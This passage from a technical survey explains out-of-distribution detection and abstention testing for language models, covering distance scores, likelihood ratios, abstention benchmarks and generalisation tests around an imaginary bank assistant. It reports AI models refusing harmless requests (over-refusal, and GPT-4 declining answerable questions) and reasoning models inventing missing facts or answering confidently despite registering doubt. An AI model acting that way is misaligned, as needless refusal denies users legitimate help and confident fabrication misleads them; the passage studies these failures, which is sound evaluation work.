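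| Travel (near-OOD) | Mahalanobis | 0.895 | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.959 |
| | MSP | 0.584 | 0.639 | 0.650 | 0.739 |

Cosine scores were close to the Mahalanobis scores throughout, reaching 0.956 on banking and 0.976 on travel with the 65B model. Energy scores were at least as erratic as MSP scores, falling to 0.368 on film reviews. Liu and colleagues expected both energy and MSP to do badly on frozen models, which have not been trained to write the label names.

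The near-OOD results did not improve steadily with model size. On banking requests, the 30B model did no better than the 7B model, and nearly all of the gain came at 65B. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID requests, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 57% of the unknown banking requests at 7B and about a quarter of them at 65B. With only one model of each size, it is hard to tell whether the gain is due to size or to something else about the largest model.

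Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7B model on the known banking intents. They varied the number of examples per intent and gave the detectors the same small number.

| Examples per intent | Accuracy on known intents | Mahalanobis AUROC | Cosine AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.905 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.882 | 0.863 | 0.962 | 0.873 |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.937 | 0.968 | 0.902 |
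| All | 0.973 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.936 |

With all the examples, the fine-tuned 7B model did about as well as the frozen 65B model, so the smaller model is the cheaper option if the bank is going to fine-tune anyway. MSP gained the most, because the model had now learned to write the labels. With one example per intent, Mahalanobis distance was useless, since the variation in an intent's embeddings can't be estimated from a single example, but the cosine score already reached 0.905. Even the best of these detectors would let a fair number of messages through. With all the examples, the cosine detector accepted 15% of the unknown banking requests at the 95% threshold.

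Liu and colleagues attribute the strength of the cosine score to the spread of LLaMA's embeddings. Across the banking requests, the average cosine similarity between two sentences was 0.55 for LLaMA-7B and 0.999 for the much smaller RoBERTa, whose sentence embeddings almost all point in nearly the same direction. The spread is probably only part of the explanation, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores and not on their size, so tiny differences in direction can be enough for a high AUROC. On 20 Newsgroups, the cosine score on a frozen RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.998, the same as on LLaMA-7B.

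The models differed more on near-OOD requests. After fine-tuning on the banking intents, RoBERTa had a Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.958 for LLaMA-7B. When "what's my account balance" was a known kind of request, RoBERTa usually accepted questions such as "what are my bills this month" as the same kind. LLaMA correctly rejected most of these, but still accepted "what is the balance on my bills" as a question about the bank balance.

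Compressing a model can also weaken a detector. When Liu and colleagues stored each number in the frozen 7B model in 8 bits instead of 32, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on film reviews fell from 0.991 to 0.955. Operators who compress a model should therefore repeat the detection test on the compressed version.

The benefit from fine-tuning was surprising in one respect, because Uppaal and colleagues had found that fine-tuning RoBERTa often harmed detection. With 20 Newsgroups as the ID dataset, RoBERTa without fine-tuning separated the posts almost perfectly from seven other datasets. In the test against RTE, it accepted none of the OOD texts at the 95% threshold, whereas the best fine-tuned version accepted 24.8%. Longer fine-tuning made detection worse, and one version's AUROC on the same pair fell from 0.955 after one pass through the training data to 0.919 after ten.

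The result reversed when the ID and OOD texts came from the same source. Uppaal and colleagues treated some categories in a collection of news headlines as ID and the others as OOD. The frozen model's Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.550, little better than guessing, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.877. Fine-tuning also raised the kNN AUROC, from 0.816 to 0.925.

They explain both results by how the embeddings cluster. The frozen model puts all news in one cluster and all film reviews in another, so a review stands out among news stories but an unfamiliar kind of news story does not. Fine-tuning splits the news cluster into one for each known category. Unfamiliar news can then fall in the gaps between these clusters, but so can texts from elsewhere.

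This doesn't explain why LLaMA kept its far-OOD performance after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues think the fine-tuning method matters. When they replaced LLaMA's token-predicting output with a conventional classifier and fine-tuned that, the distance scores got worse, as they had for RoBERTa. When they trained the model to write the label instead, the OOD texts stayed apart from the new clusters. They compared the two methods on only one ID dataset, SST-2, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

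A frozen model also can't do the bank's task. RoBERTa's accuracy on 20 Newsgroups was 5.3% before fine-tuning, about the same as guessing among 20 topics. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise. An operator with enough computing power could instead keep a frozen copy just for detection.

A detector can also earn a high AUROC by flagging a covariate shift that a classifier might well handle. With IMDB reviews as ID and SST-2 reviews as OOD, Mahalanobis distance on the frozen RoBERTa gave an AUROC of 0.996, although both datasets are film reviews with the same two labels. Li, Lu and colleagues argue more generally that such scores measure the wrong thing.

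### Scores from the text's own probability

A language model also assigns a probability, or likelihood, to any text, labelled or not, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Each extra token makes the product smaller, so flagging texts with a low likelihood tends to flag long ones. A five-token message whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2 has a likelihood of 0.2⁵, about 0.0003. A fifty-token message whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a likelihood of 0.5⁵⁰, less than a trillionth, even though the model found each token easier to predict.

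Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed this effect on real data in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. They tested Llama 2's likelihood score with 20 Newsgroups as ID and the much shorter SST-2 reviews as OOD. Its AUROC was 0.008, so it ranked more than 99% of the pairs of ID and OOD texts in the wrong order.

Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the T tokens of a text:

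perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Testers can compute perplexity for the input or for the model's output. A text can have high perplexity because it is out-of-distribution or simply because its subject is full of unusual words, and perplexity alone does not distinguish the two.

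Zhang and colleagues therefore compare two models. If a tester knew both distributions, the best possible score would be the probability of the text under the OOD distribution divided by its probability under the ID distribution, a result known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Nobody knows the OOD distribution, so they use the pre-trained base model as a stand-in, on the grounds that it has seen most kinds of human writing. The fine-tuned version of the same model represents the ID distribution. The score is

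s(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x).

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. In an invented example, the bank computes the following values:

| Message | log p under base model | log p under fine-tuned model | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer request | −22 | −10 | −12 |
| Balance question | −20 | −28 | 8 |
| Misspelt spam | −60 | −63 | 3 |

Fine-tuning has made the transfer request much more probable and the balance question less so, so the ratio separates them clearly. Effects common to both models, such as length, largely cancel out. On 20 Newsgroups and SST-2, the ratio raised AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000.

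The spam message is the least probable under both models, but its ratio is lower than the balance question's, so a threshold of 5 would miss it. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness of the ratio in a collection of text messages, where the likelihood alone detected spam with an AUROC of 0.960 and the ratio with 0.866. They point out that spammers often misspell words on purpose, which makes the base model a poor stand-in for the spam distribution. On ordinary emails from Enron, the ratio did much better, with an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.721 for the likelihood.

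The ratio did less well on requests that resembled the ID data. On CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests, its AUROC was 0.917. An older method that uses Mahalanobis distance and the intent labels reached 0.982 on the same split. Neither figure is comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who used only one domain at a time and withheld intents from it. The ratio needs no labels, but it requires running two large models on each message. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses a small auxiliary model instead of a second large one.

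The ratio had more serious problems with short questions. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems, with school mathematics as ID and general yes-or-no questions as OOD. The ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.054. When they let MetaMath answer and computed the ratio for the answer, given the question, the AUROC rose to 0.716, which is much better but still weak. The answer helps because a specialised model tends to give strange answers outside its speciality. For example, when asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, MetaMath calculated a percentage of states and concluded that there were 30 plants. However, this method requires the system to write an answer before it can decide whether to reject the question.

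### Averaging over tokens

Liu and colleagues represent a whole text by its last token's embedding. Many detectors for summarisation and translation instead average the embeddings of all the tokens, and *AP-OOD* shows how this can hide an anomaly. Suppose every ID text has two tokens, with embeddings near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every OOD text has two tokens, with embeddings near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All the averages are near (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two kinds of text, even though their token embeddings differ.

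*AP-OOD* replaces the plain average with a weighted one, which it calls attention pooling. It learns a direction w from ID texts and gives more weight to the tokens whose embeddings point that way. If Z is the matrix of a text's token embeddings, the pooled embedding is

Z softmax(β Zᵀw),

where β sets how strongly the weights favour the closest tokens. In the example above, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. Multiplying each ID token by w gives 2 and −2, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average is about 1.93. Both OOD tokens give 0, and so does their average. The squared difference between an OOD text and the typical ID text is therefore about 3.7, while for an ID text it is close to zero. The full method learns many such directions and adds up the squared differences. With β set to 0 and as many directions as the embedding has numbers, it reduces to ordinary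 Mahalanobis distance.

The main test used PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on XSUM, a set of BBC news articles. The OOD texts were articles from other news publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. At the 95% threshold, *AP-OOD* accepted 4.67% of OOD texts on average. The best earlier method, which learns to map ID texts close to a single point, accepted 27.84%, and Mahalanobis distance on plain averages accepted 39.69%.

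Most of that improvement came from the news articles. Mahalanobis distance already accepted almost none of the dialogues and 2% of the Reddit posts, but it accepted 92% of the articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, compared with 13% for *AP-OOD*. This is a covariate shift, since a CNN article needs the same kind of summary as a BBC one, but flagging the articles is still sensible if the model fails on them. *AP-OOD* cites earlier work by Ren and colleagues in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

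Translation was much harder. For a model trained to translate English into French, the average share of OOD texts accepted fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%. The share ranged from 26% for texts about information technology to 94% for a set of news stories. The news stories come from the same series of translation competitions as the training data, so they may hardly be OOD, and failing to detect them would be a minor fault.

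Perplexity gave the best earlier result on translation, although it had done badly on summaries. *AP-OOD* explains the difference by the number of acceptable outputs. An article has many good summaries, so a model can be unsure which words to write even when the article is ordinary. A sentence has fewer good translations, so uncertainty is a better sign that the input is unfamiliar. A tester who wants to use perplexity should therefore first check how varied the correct outputs are.

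### Reasoning tasks and newer models

Mathematical problems cause a further difficulty for embeddings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* that very different problems often have similar-looking answers, because the answers consist of the same digits and symbols. A question about geometry and one about shopping may both have the answer 12. The output embeddings therefore overlap, whatever the inputs were.

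Their solution is to look at how the embedding changes on its way through the model's layers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and compared it with ten harder or different sets. Up to about the 20th of the model's 32 layers, the embeddings changed little for either kind of problem. After that, the changes soon died down for ID problems but remained large for OOD ones. The score measures the Mahalanobis distance f at each layer l and averages the changes from one layer to the next:

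s(x) = (1/L) Σₗ |f(yₗ) − f(yₗ₋₁)|,

where L is the number of layers and yₗ is the average token embedding of the output at layer l. Wang and colleagues report that it beat the existing detectors on these problems.

MultiArith has only 600 problems, 240 of which the researchers kept for testing, so the experiment has little ID data. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what data Llama 2 was pre-trained on, so they counted a dataset as OOD if it exceeded the base model's abilities. The larger concern is that this makes the OOD problems both unfamiliar and too hard, and the score may reflect either. To separate the two, a tester would need problems that differ from MultiArith but that the model can solve.

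Some later work uses OOD scores to find wrong answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats next-token prediction as classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a label. One of its scores measures how far the model's last internal embedding would have to move before a different token became the most likely, averaged over the answer. A small distance suggests an error. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, this score had an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.632 for perplexity.

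That is a modest result, and it concerns whether an answer is correct, not whether the question was unfamiliar. Many OOD scores also need the average embedding of the training data, which testers usually can't compute for large models. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues instead estimated it from the model's output weights, as the point at which the model gives every token the same probability. This worked slightly better than an average computed from the training questions of the same benchmark.

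Internal scores also need to be compared with a strong detector that uses only the model's outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) built such a detector for errors by combining several output signals, then added information from the model's internal states. This raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Internal states may work well alone but add little to what the outputs already reveal. Most of the OOD studies compare single scores with each other, so they cannot rule out the same overlap.

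Leaving out a strong baseline can also make a comparison misleading. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to recognise toxic comments, then gave it school mathematics problems. At the threshold that accepted 95% of comments, MSP accepted all the problems and energy accepted 96%. Distance scores handle this kind of far-OOD test almost perfectly in other studies, but Abbas and colleagues did not include a distance score.

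To address the problem, they had a larger model, Llama 3 70B, write sample outliers, and trained the classifier to give these a label of their own. It then accepted none of the mathematics problems, and the share of film reviews it accepted fell from 92% with MSP to 10%. The classifier's accuracy on comments varied with the OOD dataset, which suggests that they trained a separate version for each. If so, they probably trained each version on outliers like those in its test, and a bank that can't predict its customers' questions should expect worse detection.

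Most of the models in these tests date from 2019 to 2024. The tests require access to a model's embeddings or token probabilities, and the companies behind the strongest commercial models often provide neither in full. Tests on those models usually rely on what the model writes. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026), for example, Anthropic's Claude, given only a prompt, either chose an intent for each request or declared it out of scope. It caught 85.6% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa caught 58.1%.

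The paper also gives F1 scores of 85.0 for Claude and 73.0 for RoBERTa, which imply that about 84% of Claude's flags were right, against 98% of RoBERTa's. RoBERTa flagged fewer inputs, so a different threshold might have closed part of the gap. With internal scores, a tester could check this by comparing the two systems at every threshold, whereas written replies allow a comparison at only one point.

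## Testing whether a model says that a request is beyond it

When testers can see only a model's replies, they usually count abstentions instead of using an OOD score. They give the model a mix of questions and tasks, some of which are beyond it. The model should decline those and answer the rest. The 2024 benchmark TrustLLM, for example, includes requests that a language model cannot carry out without outside tools.

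*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts a reply as an abstention if it avoids answering the question directly. This includes saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty, or explaining why the question can't be answered. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is for 5 mg per kilogram. The owner has not mentioned the dog's weight, so the model should ask for it.

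### Why abstention is only a proxy

The prednisone question is unanswerable but probably not out-of-distribution (OOD). People often ask about drug doses online, so a detector that compares it with web text should accept it. Conversely, some OOD messages are easy to answer. In the table, the reference distribution is the imaginary bank's transfer messages, and the bank's assistant cannot see customers' accounts.

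| Message | Relative to the transfer messages | Can the assistant answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "I would like to make a transfer." | ID | Yes |
| "Has my transfer arrived yet?" | ID | No |
| The Glasgow transfer request | OOD | Yes |
| "Who was the first American in space?" | OOD | Yes, if the bank allows it |
| A question about a fee introduced last week | OOD | No |

A model should abstain on both the question about the late transfer and the one about the new fee, but only the fee question is OOD. A model that answers the Glasgow customer correctly passes the abstention test, but that result doesn't show whether it detected the dialect as unusual.

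Refusals can also come from safety training. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and a model may then decline harmless ones that sound similar, which researchers call over-refusal. If a customer asks how fraudsters trick people into making transfers and the assistant refuses, the refusal counts as an abstention even though the assistant may be able to answer. Over-refusal can therefore make a model seem better at identifying requests it can't handle than it is.

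Kirichenko and colleagues reduce this problem by focusing on questions that have no definite answer instead of requests that break a safety or copyright policy, but they cannot remove it. One of their datasets tests for social bias, and a model may decline those questions because its developers trained it to avoid stereotypes, even if it has not detected that information is missing. A tester can check for over-refusal by adding answerable questions on the same sensitive subjects.

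Checking only a model's replies can also miss cases where the model did detect the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply, often register internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. A score computed from such a model's internal states might catch questions that its replies do not flag.

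### Counting both kinds of mistake

A tester needs two rates. The abstention rate, U, is the share of unanswerable items on which the model abstains. The needless abstention rate, N, is the share of answerable items on which it abstains. In an invented test with 100 items of each kind, three models might do as follows:

| Model | Abstentions on 100 unanswerable items | Abstentions on 100 answerable items |
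|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 |
| Selective | 70 | 10 |

The model that refuses everything is useless, but its U is 100%, 30 points better than the selective model's. Its N is also 100%, which shows the problem.

The two rates can be turned into an AUROC, which makes the test easier to compare with those in the previous section. An abstention is a score with only two values, so many pairs of items tie. If each tie counts as half, then

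AUROC = (U + 1 − N) / 2.

The selective model gets 0.8. The other two models get 0.5, the same as guessing.

Kirichenko and colleagues call U "recall" and also compute precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and F1, which combines the two. F1 needs careful interpretation because it depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable items. With 100 items of each kind, the selective model has an F1 of 0.78 and the model that refuses everything has 0.67. With 900 unanswerable items and 100 answerable ones, the selective model would score 0.82 and the model that refuses everything would score 0.95. U and N would be the same in both tests.

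### Questions about events after the cutoff

In an early test of commercial models, *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 multiple-choice news questions from RealtimeQA, which draws on outlets such as CNN. GPT-4 had little information about events after September 2021, so the researchers treated 855 questions from 2020 as ID and 263 questions from January to March 2023 as OOD. They ran the test twice, once with the original choices and once with "I don't know" added.

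They measured accuracy on all questions, the refusal rate, and "meaningful accuracy", which is accuracy on only the questions the model answered. In the second run, choosing "I don't know" counted as a refusal.

| Choices | Model | Year of questions | Accuracy | Refusal rate | Meaningful accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-3.5 | 2020 | 73.5% | 15.9% | 87.3% |
| | | 2023 | 44.5% | 35.7% | 69.2% |
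| | GPT-4 | 2020 | 77.4% | 14.7% | 90.8% |
| | | 2023 | 20.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| With "I don't know" | GPT-3.5 | 2020 | 69.9% | 13.7% | 81.0% |
| | | 2023 | 32.3% | 50.6% | 65.4% |
| | GPT-4 | 2020 | 60.8% | 36.7% | 96.1% |
| | | 2023 | 9.5% | 89.0% | 86.2% |

Accuracy alone would be misleading here. On the 2023 questions with the original choices, GPT-4 was less than half as accurate as GPT-3.5, mainly because it refused to answer most of them. It gave wrong answers to 7% of the questions, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5.

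The extra choice made GPT-4 more cautious about both years. On the 2020 questions, its wrong answers fell from 8% to 2%, but its correct answers also fell, from 77% to 61%. It was evidently choosing "I don't know" for many questions it could answer. Its refusals also became slightly worse at detecting 2023 questions, with AUROC falling from 0.79 to 0.76.

The extra choice led GPT-3.5 to refuse many more of the 2023 questions and slightly fewer of the 2020 ones. Its refusals therefore separated the two years better, and its AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.68. Wang and colleagues still concluded that the choice did not help GPT-3.5 to recognise uncertain questions, because its meaningful accuracy, which measures how often the remaining answers are right, fell.

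A question's date is also an imperfect sign that it is unanswerable. Wang and colleagues found that the models could infer some of the 2023 answers. With the original choices, GPT-4 was right on 74% of the 2023 questions it answered, far more than the 25% expected from guessing among four choices. The scoring counts a refusal on a 2023 question as a success even if the model could have worked out the answer.

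*DecodingTrust* tests generalisation separately, by changing the style of the text. The researchers took 872 sentences from SST-2 film reviews, altered the words or rewrote the whole sentence, and asked the models whether each was positive or negative. GPT-4's accuracy was 94.4% on the originals, 92.7% with Shakespearean words swapped in, and 83.1% when a program rewrote the sentences in the style of the Bible. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same three versions was 88.7%, 83.3% and 63.1%.

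The rewriting may have caused part of the drop by obscuring some reviewers' opinions. When the same program turned the sentences into tweets, a style common online, GPT-4 still lost about four points.

Wang and colleagues treated both the news questions and the style changes as tests of out-of-distribution robustness. But a model did well on the news test by refusing questions about 2023, and on the style test by labelling the altered sentences correctly.

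### Unanswerable questions and reasoning models

Kirichenko and colleagues built a much broader test from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sort the questions into six scenarios, which can overlap. The bank questions in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | "What will a pound be worth in dollars in 2050?" |
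| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "Why did you abolish transfers last year?" |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | "What does a transfer abroad cost now?" |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a personal view | "Is it better to save or to enjoy life?" |
| Underspecified context | The facts given are incomplete | "I sent half my balance. How much was that?" |
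| Underspecified intent | The request itself is unclear | "Can you change it?" |

Only the stale questions depend directly on the training data's cutoff date. The others would be unanswerable however much text the developers had collected, so the benchmark as a whole is a weak test of whether a model detects unfamiliar inputs.

Some of the mathematics and science questions come in matched pairs. The researchers made each pair by copying an answerable problem and deleting everything before its final question, which removed facts needed for the answer. Both versions are about the same subject, so a model cannot do well by declining every question on that subject.

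The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama 3.1. The share of unanswerable questions they abstained on ranged from nearly all in a set of "known unknowns" to almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Size made little difference. Averaged over the datasets, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

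To isolate the effect of reasoning training, two reasoning models were compared with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Recall was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It fell even in mathematics and science, although s1.1 answered more of the answerable problems correctly than Qwen did.

Letting s1.1 reason for longer did not help it abstain. As the limit on its reasoning rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved, but abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning the researchers could not inspect.

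The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. Counting doubts in the working as abstentions raised recall but lowered precision. Precision fell particularly sharply for models such as s1.1, whose training encourages them to question their own steps at length.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards correct final answers. They found some support in Tülu 3, whose developers released a model after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on instructions and then on people's preferences improved abstention in most scenarios, though not on questions with underspecified context. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then made abstention worse. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from two pairs of models and one training series, all from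 2025 or earlier. More recent results show that a reasoning model can abstain often.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, contains only questions that have answers and tests whether a model declines those it cannot answer correctly. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models have no search tools and are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer.

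A second model grades each reply. If c replies are correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a),

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a),

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. It is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, but only 20 of its 80 answers, or 25%, are wrong.

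The table shows results from October and November 2026 on version 1.1 of the benchmark. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The last column is the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly.

| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | About 65–79% | 59% | About 12–21% |
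| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 58% | 11% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 48% | 4% | About 2% |

The figures for Claude and Gemini come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by Artificial Analysis. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its index of 48. If c and i are the shares of all questions answered correctly and incorrectly, then c − i = 0.48 and i = 0.5 × (1 − c), so c is about 0.65. The hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), also by Artificial Analysis, which ranks Astra second in accuracy to Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Fable's accuracy as 79%, so Astra's should lie between Opus's 65% and 79%.

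Fable also has the highest index, 67, which implies wrong answers to about 12% of all questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. It leads because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it gives a wrong answer instead of declining on more than half of the rest. Ranked by hallucination rate alone, it would be close to GPT-6.2 Astra and far below both Gemini models.

A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, which presumably declined almost every question. The index does not fully solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model declining every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

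A more basic limitation is that AA-Omniscience cannot measure needless abstention separately. If a model declines a question it could have answered, its accuracy falls, but the reply counts towards a and lowers the hallucination rate. Suppose the model that got 60 questions right became more cautious, so that it got 45 right and 5 wrong and declined 50. Its hallucination rate would fall from 50% to 9%, partly because it now declines 15 questions it can answer. To find out how much of Gemini's low rate comes from caution of this kind, a tester could make the model answer the questions it declined and count how many it gets right.

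Each model's rate also depends on a different set of questions, because models fail on different ones. The questions that Fable misses are probably more obscure than those that Argon misses. In the original version, fewer than 2% of the questions had answers that first became available in 2025, so most of the facts could have appeared in the models' pre-training data. AA-Omniscience measures how well a model recognises gaps in its memory, which is different from noticing an unfamiliar kind of input.

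### How the prompt, the questions and the judge change the result

Changing a benchmark's questions can change a model's hallucination rate a great deal. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon's rate as 15% at high effort. The company then removed public questions and ones that had become too easy, added new ones and revised ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Argon's rate on the new version was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. A comparison between the two models therefore depends on the version used.

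Gemini 4 Carbon's rate also varied with the effort setting, from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort. This fits the finding that longer reasoning does not help s1.1 to abstain, although the comparison covers only one model.

Instructions also affect how often a model abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that described when a model should not give a definite answer. The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision. The researchers doubt that it improves the models' underlying ability to reason about uncertainty, but the higher recall is useful to an operator either way.

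Examples in the prompt can make a model refuse less often, even when it doesn't know the answer. When Wang and colleagues put five news questions with answers before each 2020 question, GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 15.9% to 1.3%. Its accuracy hardly changed, but wrong answers rose from 11% to 27% of all questions. GPT-4 also refused less often, but its accuracy rose from 77% to 84%. When the five examples were about machine learning instead, GPT-4 refused slightly more often. A bank that adds sample conversations to its assistant's prompt should therefore repeat the abstention test.

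Finally, each reply has to be classified as an abstention or an answer, and when there are thousands of replies, the judge is usually another language model. Kirichenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which was right on 88% of human-labelled replies. Errors of this size can hide real differences between models. If the judge mislabels 12% of abstentions and 12% of answers, a model that abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions will appear to abstain on 73%, and one that abstains on 20% will appear to abstain on 27%. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 46. The human-labelled replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge's accuracy may differ on replies from reasoning models.

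Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge because it agreed with human graders more often than three other models did. Their grading rules also affect the scores. If the correct answer is software version "1.5.0", the reply "1.5" counts as incorrect, and so as a hallucination. If a model says it does not know who proposed an idea but suggests two people, one of them correct, the reply counts as an abstention.

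The two benchmarks would probably classify a hedged answer differently. If a customer asks what a transfer costs and the assistant replies "Probably £5, but I'm not certain," the judge could call the reply an abstention under Kirichenko and colleagues' definition, because it communicates uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues' rules seem to count it as an attempt, and as a hallucination if the fee is £6.

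## Testing generalisation on shifted data

In a generalisation test, unlike an abstention test, the model has to attempt every item, so a refusal counts as an error.

### Running the test

The tester picks one source as the reference distribution, then fine-tunes the model on examples from it or includes a few in the prompt. The tester measures in-distribution (ID) accuracy on held-out examples from the same source, then runs the same model on texts from other sources that use the same set of labels and reports accuracy for each source.

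For the imaginary bank's transfer classifier, the results might look like this:

| Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard English, kept out of training (ID) | 95% |
| Messages full of typos | 92% |
| Transcripts of phone calls | 88% |
| Messages in Scots | 72% |

The average OOD accuracy is 84%, which is 11 points below the ID accuracy. The worst-case accuracy is 72%. The bank needs both figures, because a classifier that scored 84% on each of the three shifted sets would have the same average but serve Scots speakers much better.

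Yu and colleagues note that researchers who study subpopulation shift usually report accuracy for the group on which the model does worst, whereas those who study domain generalisation usually report average accuracy. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing service for language models, combines results from different shifts into one robustness score. This score is useful for ranking models, but a bank could not use it to identify which customers a model serves poorly.

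The labels must also mean the same thing in every source. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) calls a change in their meaning concept shift, and Hupkes and colleagues' evaluation card calls it label shift. Suppose the staff who labelled the bank's training file treated "I sent it to the wrong person" as a request to cancel, but those who labelled the Scots messages treated it as a request to trace. A model that applied the training rule perfectly would be marked wrong on the Scots version.

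Two datasets can share the same label names but apply them differently. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used only OOD datasets with the same types of label as the training data. In one of its tasks, models judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The OOD version of this task took multiple-choice questions from school English exams and counted sentences with a wrong answer filled in as unacceptable. One example is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't", which some readers would call a contradiction instead of a grammatical error. The best model's score fell from 74 to 38, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, but people scored only 59 on the exam sentences, so part of the model's drop may come from how the sentences were labelled.

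The human score is a useful check because the annotators worked under similar conditions to the models. They read instructions and a few in-distribution examples, then labelled 1,000 items from each out-of-distribution dataset. If people also do badly on a shifted dataset, the tester should check its labels before concluding that the model generalises poorly.

The tester also must not use the OOD test set to choose a model. If the bank saves ten versions of its classifier during fine-tuning and reports the one that does best on Scots, it has used the Scots messages to select the model, so they no longer show how the model handles an unfamiliar dialect. Yu and colleagues treat both this and contamination from pre-training as leaks of test data.

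### Effective robustness

A small gap between ID and OOD scores does not necessarily mean good OOD performance. In GLUE-X, the model T5-small averaged 80.4 on the ID tests and 65.4 on the OOD tests, a gap of 15 points. ELECTRA-base averaged 85.9 and 67.8, a gap of 18 points. Ranking the two models by gap would favour T5-small, although ELECTRA-base scored higher on both kinds of test.

Effective robustness is a way to separate the two effects. It is the part of a model's OOD accuracy that its ID accuracy does not predict:

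effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy),

where β is a trend fitted to the results of other models. Suppose the bank has tested many earlier classifiers, and their accuracy on Scots was usually about 0.8 times their ID accuracy. It now tests two new ones:

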